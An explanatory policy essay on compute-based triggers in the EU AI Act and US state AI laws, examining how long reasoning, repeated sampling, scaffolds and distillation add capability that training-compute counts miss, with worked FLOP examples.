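# Training-compute triggers in AI law and the capability added after training

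## How a training-compute trigger works

A training-compute trigger is a legal threshold based on the amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model. Once a model passes the threshold, its developer takes on extra duties, such as testing it for dangerous abilities or reporting accidents to a regulator. The amount is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation. The European Union's AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and state laws in California and New York set it ten times higher, at 10^26.

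Legislators care about what a model can do, but that is hard to write into a statute. Training compute, the total FLOP used to produce a model, is much easier to write into one, and models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. However, capabilities can keep growing after training. Whoever runs a finished model can get better results by using more computation on each task, and training compute doesn't include that computation.

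### From pretraining to use

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a procedure for combining them with text. The model processes text in tokens, small units that are often only part of a word. To set the parameters during pretraining, the developer's computers run trillions of tokens through the model, compare its prediction of each next token with the real one, and adjust every parameter slightly to reduce the error. This single run has traditionally taken most of the training computation because there is so much text.

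Fine-tuning repeats the procedure on far fewer tokens, typically chosen examples of instructions and good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, a scoring rule or a second model grades them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Heim and Koessler put fine-tuning at around 1 per cent of pretraining compute in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). The largest share they knew of was about 14 per cent, excluding a small robotics model. The share may well be higher today, because these figures predate reasoning models, which developers train largely through reinforcement learning to write out intermediate steps before answering.

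Inference compute is the FLOP used to run a model after training, to answer a request or do a task. One request uses very little compared with a training run, but a popular model handles an enormous number of them. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo et al., 2025) notes that the running total can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The total matters for some harms, such as disinformation at scale, because it determines how many copies of a model can work at once. A model's ability to solve a hard problem depends more on the compute used on that one problem.

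### Three ways to get more from a finished model

The simplest way to add capability after training is to let the model reason for longer. A model generates one token at a time, and everything it has generated so far feeds into the next one. If it writes out intermediate steps, the final answer can build on them. A user can prompt the model to do this by including worked examples (chain-of-thought prompting), while reasoning models are trained to do it. In both cases the main control is the token budget, the number of tokens the model may use on a task.

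A model's answers to the same question usually vary by chance, so a user can ask it a hundred times and keep the best answer. This technique, called repeated sampling, is useful when someone can tell which answer is best, for example by running a program's tests or checking a formal proof.

A scaffold, which evaluators often call a harness, is software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop for acting in steps, so that it can search the web, run code, look at the result and try again. Sexton (2026) gives OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and OpenClaw as examples in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the American think tank Third Way, and says that such systems fall outside rules written for models.

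None of this requires the developer's involvement. A customer can build the scaffold, and so can a stranger using an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Developers can also use these techniques on purpose. Pistillo and colleagues point out that a company could move some of its spending from training to inference and get an equally capable system with less training compute.

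### The arithmetic, with an example

The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, gives an approximation that developers can use to work out their training compute:

C = 6 × P × D

C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The formula applies to large, dense models built on the transformer, the standard design for language models. In a dense model, every parameter takes part in processing every token. Aktagon's *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, an online summary of a 2020 OpenAI paper, breaks the 6 into two parts. Running a token forward through the model to get a prediction takes about 2 operations per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how much each parameter contributed to the error, takes about 4.

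Training a dense model with 100 billion (10^11) parameters on 15 trillion (1.5 × 10^13) tokens takes 6 × 10^11 FLOP per token, or 9 × 10^24 FLOP in total. That is 10% below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

Generating text needs only the forward pass, so each token takes roughly 2 × P FLOP, here 2 × 10^11. The table shows the compute for some illustrative workloads at this rate.

| What the example model does | Tokens | FLOP |
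|---|---|---|
| Training | 1.5 × 10^13 | 9 × 10^24 |
| One short answer | 500 | 10^14 |
| One answer with long reasoning | 20,000 | 4 × 10^15 |
| 100 attempts with long reasoning | 2 million | 4 × 10^17 |
| A scaffold working through a long task | 10 million | 2 × 10^18 |

The long task uses 20,000 times as much compute as the short answer, but still less than a millionth of the compute used in training. Adding the compute spent on one task to the training total would therefore barely change the total, however much better the result. Combined use by many people can match the training compute, though. Training this model took as much compute as generating 45 trillion tokens, and 100 million people each using 2,000 tokens a day would reach that total in about seven and a half months.

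Both formulas are rough. They leave out the work of comparing each new token with the tokens before it, which grows with the length of the text. The Commission treats this work as negligible for a model that is large relative to its input. That is reasonable for training, but long reasoning and scaffolds can make the text very long, which raises the computation per token above 2 × P. Reading a prompt also takes computation. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some of their parameters, so they use less computation than the formulas suggest. Reinforcement learning uses more than 6 × P × D because the model has to generate its attempts before it can learn from them.

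### Why lawmakers chose training compute

The scientific case for a training-compute trigger rests on scaling laws, though the practical case matters at least as much. *Scaling laws for neural language models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) found that a model's loss, the error in its predictions, falls smoothly as model size, data and training compute grow, with some trends holding across more than seven orders of magnitude. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable.

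Developers can work out a model's training compute before training starts, because they settle the model's size and the amount of data before committing thousands of chips to the run. Regulators can therefore ask for precautions during training, such as protection against theft. A test of the finished model would come too late to prompt these precautions.

After training, the same figure can also be calculated from hardware use. The Commission's formula multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed actually achieved. At the Commission's figures for Nvidia's H100 chip, a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 50 per cent utilisation, training the example model would take 10,000 chips three weeks. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, so an outsider could check the claim without seeing the model's design. The Commission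 accepts estimates within 30 per cent, so an estimate for the example model could range from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25, on either side of the EU's threshold.

The figure also allows comparison between companies, because the number of operations stays the same whatever hardware performs them. Hooker (2024), the best-known critic of these triggers, grants this point in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*.

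Finally, a high threshold covers few models. Heim and Koessler estimated that renting the chips would cost about $7 million for a 10^25 run and about $70 million for a 10^26 run, on optimistic prices and without staff or experiments, which leaves out most universities and start-ups. This advantage is shrinking as more models pass the threshold, and regulators' workload will grow unless the threshold is raised. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler could name one model in the EU whose developer had officially reported passing 10^25, plus a handful that outsiders estimated had done so. By June 2025 there were at least 30, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI that Sexton cites. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median projections of 165 models above 10^25 and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028.

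### Trigger and duty

The trigger determines whether a law covers a model or company, and therefore whether the law's duties apply. In the EU, the provider of a model above the compute threshold must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The California and New York laws require incident reports and published risk assessments, among other things.

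Inference compute can affect the result of a required evaluation, but not whether a model meets the trigger. An evaluator can account for it by giving the model tools and a large token budget, whereas the trigger is a number fixed by the end of training. At 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the example model stays under the EU's threshold however well it performs inside a scaffold, and its provider owes none of the duties above unless the Commission designates the model individually. Training the same design on 20 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion would take 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the threshold.

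### First filter or poor proxy

Heim and Koessler, both then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, defend the trigger for a limited purpose. They divide the lawmaker's problem into five questions: which risks to counter, which models could pose them, which metric identifies those models, what threshold to set, and what to require of models above it. They argue that training compute is a good metric for identifying the models but should have little influence on what the law requires of them. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, but each correlation is loose, so they call compute a "very crude proxy for risk". Crossing the threshold should therefore trigger cheap, reversible requirements, such as notification and testing, and the test results should determine the expensive ones.

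EU law already uses a similar trigger for online platforms. Those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks they create, though the user count does not itself measure harm. Heim and Koessler add that a compute trigger is hard to evade, because a developer who cuts compute without changing the training method gets a worse model. A developer could evade a benchmark trigger by training the model to score low.

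They recognized the problem of capability gains after training but decided against counting the compute behind them, because scaling laws describe pretraining, fine-tuning added little to the total, and remeasuring each modified version would burden many downstream developers. They proposed that regulators instead set the threshold with finished products such as ChatGPT in mind, perhaps an order of magnitude lower to leave room for better techniques. In 2024, they forecast that such techniques would improve most models together and thought it unlikely that a small model could overtake one that had used orders of magnitude more compute.

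Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, thinks the first filter itself is faulty. Her essay describes the link between compute and risk as "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". She argues that scaling laws predict loss but are much worse at predicting which abilities appear at what scale, so no one can justify choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number. Small models have also improved fast. On one public leaderboard, the best score among models of up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 per cent in two years, and Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily beats BLOOM, with 176 billion.

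This evidence is weaker than it looks, because training compute depends on the amount of training text as well as the number of parameters. In two of the Commission's worked examples, a model with 600 million parameters used 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, while one with 3.8 billion used 7.5 × 10^22, because the smaller model trained on eleven times as much text. A small model that beats a large one may have used more compute per parameter, better data, or a newer method. The leaderboard does show that models trained with a fixed amount of compute become more capable as methods improve, which Heim and Koessler accept.

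Her other, more basic objection is that training FLOP leaves out chain-of-thought reasoning, best-of-n sampling, longer inputs and access to outside documents, all of which can make a model more capable and riskier. It also describes a single model, while the public mostly encounters systems that combine several models and tools. Instead of a fixed threshold, she would have regulators examine the top 5 to 10 per cent of each year's models, ranked on an index of several measures.

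Both sides cite a 2023 study by Davidson and colleagues for how much capability can be added after training. Heim and Koessler report its estimate as gains equivalent to a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, while Hooker describes a 5- to 20-fold gain in performance, which is a different and much larger claim. On Heim and Koessler's reading, the example model, suitably enhanced, would perform like one trained with between 4.5 × 10^25 and 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP. The low end exceeds the EU's threshold, and the high end also exceeds the American one.

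The disagreement is then about how those gains are distributed. If every model gains roughly the same amount, the ranking by training compute stays the same, and a regulator can correct for the gain once by lowering the threshold. If the gain depends on how much a user spends on a task, two copies of the same model can differ greatly in ability, and a regulator cannot distinguish them using any figure fixed at the end of training.

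## What the EU AI Act counts towards its 10^25 threshold

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model belongs to this class because of its capabilities. Passing 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that it has those capabilities, and the European Commission can add models that never reach the threshold. Capability gained after training could therefore bring a model into this class through the compute count or through a Commission decision. The count misses nearly all of this added capability. The Commission's power is wider, but it is unclear whether it covers abilities that come from software around a model.

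### How a model enters the class

Article 51, as currently worded on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* page, sets two conditions, and a model needs to meet only one. Either the model has "high impact capabilities", judged with suitable technical tools such as benchmarks, or the Commission decides, using the criteria in Annex XIII, that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can make this decision, known as designation, on its own initiative or after a warning from the scientific panel, a group of experts who advise it.

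Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission treats this as a standard that rises as the best models improve, so a model that matched the leaders in 2024 could fall well short of them two years later without changing.

Article 51(2) presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP of cumulative compute has high-impact capabilities unless its provider shows otherwise. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that the model will pass it. The Commission expects developers to estimate the total before the main pretraining run and, if the estimate is below 10^25, to keep monitoring it.

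On a literal reading, a model below the threshold could also meet the capability condition, because that condition doesn't mention compute. If the example model from the previous section, with 100 billion parameters and 9 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, matched the best models in the world, it would have high-impact capabilities by definition. Under the guidelines, the duties start as soon as a model meets either condition. However, the guidelines leave the measuring tools to later legislation, and without it a provider has to notify the Commission only if its model passes 10^25 FLOP or results from a large modification of a systemic-risk model. A provider below the threshold has no official test to run and nothing to report, so in practice its model becomes subject to the duties only if the Commission designates it.

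### Arguing a model out of the class

Under Article 52(2), a provider that notifies the European Commission can argue that its model is an exception and presents no systemic risk. The burden of proof is on the provider, which should submit actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission also strongly advises providers to include any other information that bears on the model's capabilities, such as "expected tool use, and expected context length".

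This is one of the few places where the guidelines take account of what happens to a model after training. For example, a provider might train a model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP that scores modestly in a plain chat test, but plan to sell it with code tools and room for very long inputs. The Commission could weigh those plans and refuse the exception. If the model had been trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and sold in the same way, the provider would have had no reason to notify the Commission, so there would be no exception to decide on.

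Promises of safety measures don't help a provider's case, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to reduce. The provider's duties continue while the Commission reviews its arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the provider must still notify it again when the relevant facts change substantially, and the Commission can designate the model later. A provider that won an exception for a chat model and then released a powerful scaffold for it would probably have to notify again.

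### "Prior to deployment"

Article 51 refers to the computation used to train a model but doesn't define it. Recital 111, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, comes closest to defining it. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* page, the count covers activities and methods "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". The recital's examples are pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

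The words "prior to deployment" exclude inference by users. When a customer lets a model reason for 20,000 tokens, or someone runs it a hundred times inside a scaffold, the computation happens after deployment and does not change the parameters. The word "training" in the article also suggests that this computation does not count. The legislators recognised in the same recital that a model's full range of capabilities may be easier to understand once it is on the market and organisations are using it.

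It is less clear whether fine-tuning after release counts. In its guidelines, the European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of the main pretraining run, including work after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle, and it tells providers to monitor training compute throughout. On this view, a provider's later fine-tuning counts. A provider could reply that the recital covers only compute used before deployment. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle such a disagreement.

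### What providers add up

The annex to the guidelines turns recital 111 into rules for counting compute. As a general rule, providers should include all compute that "contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities", and in particular any that directly contributes to updating the parameters. The Commission offers this rule as an interpretation of the recital, and the items it tells providers to include are all steps in producing the parameters. The rule therefore does not seem to cover the compute a model uses to reason at length for a user, although its wording alone could.

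| Compute spent on | Counts towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Training earlier models whose parameters the developer merged into this one or started from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the parent model used in distillation | No |
| Training reward models and value functions | No |
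| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) | No |
| Research and failed experiments that only taught the staff something | No |
| Answering customers' requests | No |

The last row follows from the recital, and the others come from the annex. Synthetic data is model-generated text or other material, which developers use for training when human-written data is scarce or poor. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the European Commission counts the computation for all 100, because the developer needed all of them to find the 10. The Commission exempts publicly accessible synthetic data because a developer may be unable to distinguish it from the rest of the public internet.

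The Act doesn't count the compute used to train a parent model, whose outputs another model learns to imitate in distillation; a reward model, which grades attempts during reinforcement learning; or a value function, which predicts how well an attempt will turn out. Yet all three can have a large effect on the final model. The Act also leaves out evaluations, which makes sense because they don't make the model more capable and counting them would penalise providers that test more.

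The guidelines don't specifically mention the attempts that a model generates during reinforcement learning. These attempts are unpublished data that the model learns from, so the compute used to generate them appears to count under both the synthetic data rule and the general rule. It is less clear whether the compute for running a reward model to grade the attempts counts. For reward models, the annex excludes only the compute used to train them, and the general rule suggests that running them counts.

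### The same tokens, counted and uncounted

Suppose that 6 trillion of the example model's 15 trillion training tokens were synthetic, and that its developer generated them privately with an earlier model of the same size. Training on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Generating 6 × 10^12 tokens at 2 × 10^11 FLOP each adds 1.2 × 10^24, for a total of 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the threshold. If the developer had kept only one sample in ten, the generation alone would have taken 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

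Now suppose that none of the training data was synthetic, and that the finished model instead generates 6 trillion tokens for customers. At 2,000 tokens a day each, 100 million people would use that many in a month. The chips do as much arithmetic as before, but the count stays at 9 × 10^24 FLOP because these tokens were not used for training.

A developer who published the 6 trillion synthetic tokens could apparently leave out the computation used to generate them and report 9 × 10^24 FLOP again, but competitors could then use the data. A developer might also train its next model on saved customer conversations. Because these conversations aren't public, the computation that generated the model's side of them would count on a strict reading, even though the developer originally used it to serve customers. The guidelines don't cover this case.

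In the synthetic-data example, the true figure of 1.02 × 10^25 is 13 per cent above 9 × 10^24. That is within the European Commission's 30 per cent error margin, so a provider could arrive at the lower figure in good faith and not notify. But the margin exists because compute is difficult to estimate, and providers have to document their assumptions. A provider that knew about the synthetic data couldn't use the margin to justify leaving it out.

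The gap can be much larger with distillation. Suppose a parent model has a trillion parameters and took 10^26 FLOP to train. Its developer uses it to generate a trillion tokens, which takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer then trains a student with 20 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, including these, which takes another 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The student's count is 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the threshold, and excludes the parent's 10^26. If the student comes close to the parent on some dangerous task, the count will not reflect it.

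The student might still come under the Act if the same company made both models. The Commission uses the word "model" broadly and names distillation as one of the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. It could argue that the student is a later stage of a parent that is already a systemic-risk model. But the exclusion for parents applies even when the parent and the model in question are the same, which is hard to reconcile with that argument. The argument would not cover a student made by a different company.

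### When a model's own outputs train its successor

Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes a way for inference to feed back into training, known as iterated distillation and amplification. A developer lets a model reason at length, or make many attempts, so that it produces better answers than it could give quickly. The developer then trains a successor to give answers of that quality straight away, has the successor reason at length, and repeats the process. Each round turns a gain that required extra inference on every task into a permanent one stored in the parameters.

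Much of the compute in this loop counts towards the EU threshold. If the developer gives the example model 10 million problems and the model makes 100 attempts at each, with 20,000 tokens of reasoning per attempt, it generates 2 × 10^13 tokens, which takes 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Training on the best attempt at each problem takes another 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Generating the data takes 33 times as much compute as training on it, and all the compute used for generation counts under the rule on discarded samples.

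The total also depends on how the developer makes the successor. If the developer continues training the same parameters, the original 9 × 10^24 FLOP stays in the count, which reaches 1.3 × 10^25 after one round and about 3 × 10^25 after five. If the developer instead pretrains a new model of the same size for each round, the previous model is a distillation parent and its training compute is not counted. The count is then 1.3 × 10^25 after every round, even though the fifth model benefits from all the earlier work.

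The EU's count includes inference that a developer uses to make a model. The count doesn't change if a customer uses the same technique once that model is on sale, for example by giving it 100 attempts at a problem.

### Companies that modify someone else's model

Many of those who improve a model after release have no connection with its developer. The AI Act doesn't specify when they become providers of the modified model and take on a provider's duties. The European Commission considers them providers only if their modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

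For the example model, a third of the original training compute is 3 × 10^24 FLOP. A modifier who can't find out or estimate the original figure uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other general-purpose model, since the Commission's threshold for general-purpose models is 10^23. The example model isn't a systemic-risk model, so a modifier who doesn't know its training compute faces a limit 90 times lower than one who does. Ordinary fine-tuning at 1 per cent of the original compute would exceed the lower limit. A modifier who exceeds the limit has fairly light duties, mostly documenting the changes and the new training data.

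Anyone who modifies a systemic-risk model using more than a third of its original training compute becomes the provider of a new systemic-risk model and must notify the Commission. The Commission reasons that the original provider can't be expected to foresee the effects of such a large change. It concedes that few modifications currently reach this level and describes the criterion as mainly forward-looking.

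The rule leaves a gap for models trained with just under 10^25 FLOP. Suppose another company fine-tunes the example model with 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, bringing the total to 1.05 × 10^25. That would exceed the threshold if one company had done both stages. But the original provider didn't do the fine-tuning, and the modifier used only a sixth of the original compute, so neither would normally have the duties of a systemic-risk provider.

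Building a scaffold can't meet the one-third criterion, because it changes no parameters and so uses no training compute, however many tokens the scaffold uses. The European Commission's published answers to common questions state the criterion more firmly than the guidelines do, describing modifiers as becoming providers "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute.

A company that builds a scaffold around a model without changing the model's parameters would be hard to classify as the provider of a "modified" model. The guidelines treat building a model into a system as separate from modifying it, and they explain the one-third figure entirely in terms of further training. The test behind that figure does sound as if it could apply to scaffolds, whose purpose is to change performance. The guidelines refer to the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product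 rules, under which important changes intended to alter a product's original performance can make it a new product.

### Models inside AI systems

The Act has separate rules for AI systems, which are products built on models. A model with a scaffold around it is normally an AI system. In the guidelines, the European Commission explains who is responsible for the model in several arrangements.

If a company puts its own model into its own product, as OpenAI does with Codex, the model counts as being on the market, and the company must meet the obligations for models as well as any for AI systems. If a company builds a product on someone else's model, the developer remains responsible for the model and the builder is responsible for the product. However, if the developer has clearly excluded its model from the EU market, a builder who sells a product containing the model in the EU becomes the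 model's provider.

None of these rules adds to the compute count. Even when a builder inherits the model duties, the model's training compute determines their level. A scaffold that made the example model ten times more useful would leave it in the same class.

The duties for systems don't fill the gap, because they depend mainly on what a system is for. High-risk uses include credit scoring and critical infrastructure, and a general agent for research or programming doesn't become high-risk by being very capable. *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*, a legal commentary on Mondaq, compares a high-risk system to a supersonic aircraft and a systemic-risk model to a powerful jet engine that could go into many machines. Most of the high-risk rules also don't apply until December 2027 or August 2028.

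The postponement is part of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It also makes the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, solely responsible for supervising most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, so the office can examine a company's model and scaffold together. National authorities will still supervise most scaffolds that other companies build. The model's classification is the same in both cases.

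### Could the Commission designate a model that is strong only with a scaffold?

Suppose the example model is unremarkable as a chatbot. Six months after its release, a third party publishes a scaffold that uses 10 million tokens per task and makes the model as good as the world's best at breaking into computer networks. The training compute is still 9 × 10^24 FLOP, so the only practical way to bring the model into the systemic-risk class is designation under Annex XIII.

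There is a good textual case that the Commission could designate a model below the threshold because of capability added by a scaffold. According to the AI Act Service Desk, the designation criteria include a model's autonomy, its scalability, "the tools it has access to" and its number of users. A scaffold supplies tools and makes a model more autonomous. The European Commission presents designation as a way to reach models below the threshold that may pose systemic risks, and a separate set of its questions and answers lists capability evaluations and access to tools among the grounds. The Commission can also designate a model after release, when evidence about scaffolds would appear.

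The main difficulty is that the Commission has to designate a model, but the ability in this case comes from a model and a software scaffold together. The developer could object that it didn't give the model these tools. It would have to test the model, reduce risks and report incidents because of something a stranger had built. The Commission could answer that the scaffold only brings out what the parameters already make possible, and that anyone with access to the model can do the same. This answer is strongest for a simple, public scaffold and weaker for one that contains most of the expertise, such as a specialised search program that uses the model for one small step.

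The legal standard is equivalence with the most advanced models, and those models also improve with scaffolds. If the Commission compared the example model inside a scaffold with a leading model answering unaided, it would overstate how close they were. Giving both the same scaffold and token budget would be fairer, and the example model might then fall behind again. But if the leading models' published scores already come from runs with tools, testing the example model without tools would understate how close it is to them.

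The Commission's position would therefore be strong when a provider sells its own model with its own scaffold, and when the model stays near the top in a like-for-like comparison. The hardest case is a third party's scaffold for an open-weight model. Even then, the recital does not limit "tools" to those the provider supplies, and the Commission could cite this in a serious case.

Designation is slower than the presumption, since the Commission needs evidence about each model separately. The provider's duties begin only when the Commission informs it of the decision. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. Designating an open-weight model would do nothing about the copies already in circulation.

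### Changing the threshold

Article 51(3) lets the European Commission use delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, to change the thresholds and to add benchmarks and indicators as the technology develops. The Commission has indicated that it might adjust the 10^25 figure or add thresholds. It could, for example, add a benchmark that evaluators run with standard tools and a fixed token budget. Its power to redefine training compute to include users' inference is more doubtful, because "used for its training" is part of the article's basic wording and delegated acts can amend only the non-essential parts of a law.

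The growing number of models above 10^25 FLOP is a reason to raise the threshold, while better training methods and gains after training are reasons to lower it. Raising it to 10^26 would exclude many weaker models, but more models whose strength comes from scaffolds and long reasoning would then be covered only if designated individually.

The threshold was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. The Digital Omnibus amended Articles 50 and 56 but none of the articles in between, which include the classification rules. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) also appear to be unchanged. *EU AI Act News* (2026), from the law firm Mayer Brown, gives two different 2026 dates for them, but the rules it describes match the 2025 text, and the Commission's own page for the guidelines is dated 18 July 2025.

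The Commission could not enforce these rules until 2 August 2026, when its powers to evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines took effect, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Later that month it asked AI companies, some of them Chinese, for information about their safety and security measures. By October it was reviewing replies from more than 30, Arab48 reported in *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). There was no public sign by then of a delegated act on the threshold or of the designation of a model below it. This is only weak evidence that neither had happened, because the Commission hasn't named the companies it is questioning.

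## The 10^26 definition in US state laws and the broader texts before it

California, New York and Illinois define a frontier model in almost the same way, as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The definition leaves out scaffolds, long reasoning and repeated sampling. Two earlier texts were broader. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to consider what other people might build around their models. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, covered some distilled models and required developers to test what more computation at run time could do.

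### SB 1047 and its "derivatives"

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) covered a model if training it took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The cost condition could raise the compute threshold in practice. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 FLOP costs $70 million, so a developer would reach $100 million at around 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. Cheaper chips would raise that compute figure further.

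Fine-tuning had its own threshold. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost of more than $10 million, created a new covered model and became its developer. Smaller changes remained partly the original developer's problem, because its duties extended to any "covered model derivative". This category included:

- an unmodified copy of a covered model
- a copy with post-training modifications unrelated to fine-tuning
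- a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost of more than $10 million
- a copy "combined with other software"

The last item plainly covers a scaffold. The bill's definition of a post-training modification supports this reading, since it included changing a model's capabilities "by any means" and listed fine-tuning, access to tools or data, removing safeguards, and integration with other software as examples. A longer token budget is less clearly covered, since a user who lets a model reason for longer is running it rather than modifying it.

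At Heim and Koessler's prices, $10 million buys about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, so the fine-tuning item covered only fine-tuning that used between that amount and 3 × 10^25 FLOP. On a literal reading, a copy that someone fine-tuned for $1 million was not a derivative unless they also combined it with other software. The drafters may have intended to cover everything below the upper limit. The gap at the lower end mattered less because developers also had to explain how they tested for the risks of post-training modifications, a term that included fine-tuning at any price.

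None of this changed which original models the bill covered. A derivative had to start from a covered model, so a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP stayed outside the bill whatever scaffold someone added to it.

### What developers owed for other people's scaffolds

Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and sells access to it, and a customer then builds a scaffold that makes it much better at breaking into computer networks. Under SB 1047, the model inside the scaffold would have been a derivative. The customer would not have become a developer, because building a scaffold isn't fine-tuning. The original developer would have had most of the legal duties, starting before training.

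The developer first had to write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to include a testing procedure for deciding whether the model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also had to describe in detail how the tests assessed the risks of post-training modifications. A developer that tested the model only as a plain chatbot would have had trouble meeting this requirement.

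Before release, the developer had to take reasonable care to install safeguards against critical harm from the model and its derivatives. It could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable such harm. It had to re-evaluate its procedures and safeguards and the model's capabilities every year, and send the Attorney General a signed statement that included the harms derivatives might cause.

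The bill required developers to be able to shut down only the models and derivatives they controlled. Among derivatives, they had to report safety incidents only for those they controlled. A developer selling access could cut off the customer, but it had no duty to shut down a copy on someone else's computers. The definition of critical harm also excluded harm from a model combined with other software if the model hadn't materially contributed to that software's ability to do harm. If a scaffold contained nearly all of the expertise and used the model only to tidy up its reports, the model's developer would have had a good defence.

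The Attorney General could sue over violations. If a violation caused death, damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the model's training compute, or 30 per cent for a repeat violation. For a model whose training compute cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million.

### Open-weight models and the veto

Meta and other supporters of open-weight models objected that a developer can't control a model once anyone can download it. Users can remove the safeguards, add tools and run the modified model privately, and the developer can't withdraw their copies. Supporters feared that holding developers responsible for these modified versions would make it too risky to release powerful models openly.

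The bill's supporters, led by its author, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that it required reasonable care rather than a guarantee, that it applied only to very expensive models, and that the shutdown duty didn't extend to copies outside the developer's control. The blogger thezvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, judged that the bill mainly added transparency to existing law.

The supporters were right about shutdown, but that did not answer the whole objection. The ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk also applied to derivatives, with no exception for copies outside the developer's control. A company selling access could have tightened its safeguards after release if someone built a dangerous scaffold, but an open-weight developer would have had to make one judgement about all the scaffolds it could reasonably foresee, with no chance to correct it. Whether this was an unfair burden on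 open models or an accurate account of their extra risk, the bill would have put more pressure on open-weight developers as the gains available after training grew.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

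Newsom's argument about size applies to any training-compute trigger, and capability gains after training make it stronger. The derivative rules did not address it because they applied only to models that had already passed the threshold. But SB 53, which he signed a year later, has the same 10^26 threshold. It differs mainly in its requirements for developers, who must publish documents and report incidents but are not banned from releasing a risky model. It also lacks the $100 million condition, so its trigger is slightly wider than the one he vetoed.

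### New York's first version

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), or RAISE Act, used a similar test. The bill defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a compute cost of more than $100 million. The definition also included any model made by applying knowledge distillation to such a model, if the new model's own compute cost was above $5 million.

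This partly closed the gap that the EU leaves by ignoring the training compute of a distilled model's parent. A distilled model could count as a frontier model even if its own training used far less than 10^26 FLOP, because its abilities came from a parent that passed the threshold.

The $5 million condition still excluded student models that were cheap to train. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. The 20-billion-parameter student in the previous section's example used 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP in training, which would cost less than $1 million. The bill counted only the final training run, so the cost of generating the parent's outputs would not have counted toward the $5 million. A model distilled from another distilled model was also outside the definition, because the parent had to meet the 10^26 test itself.

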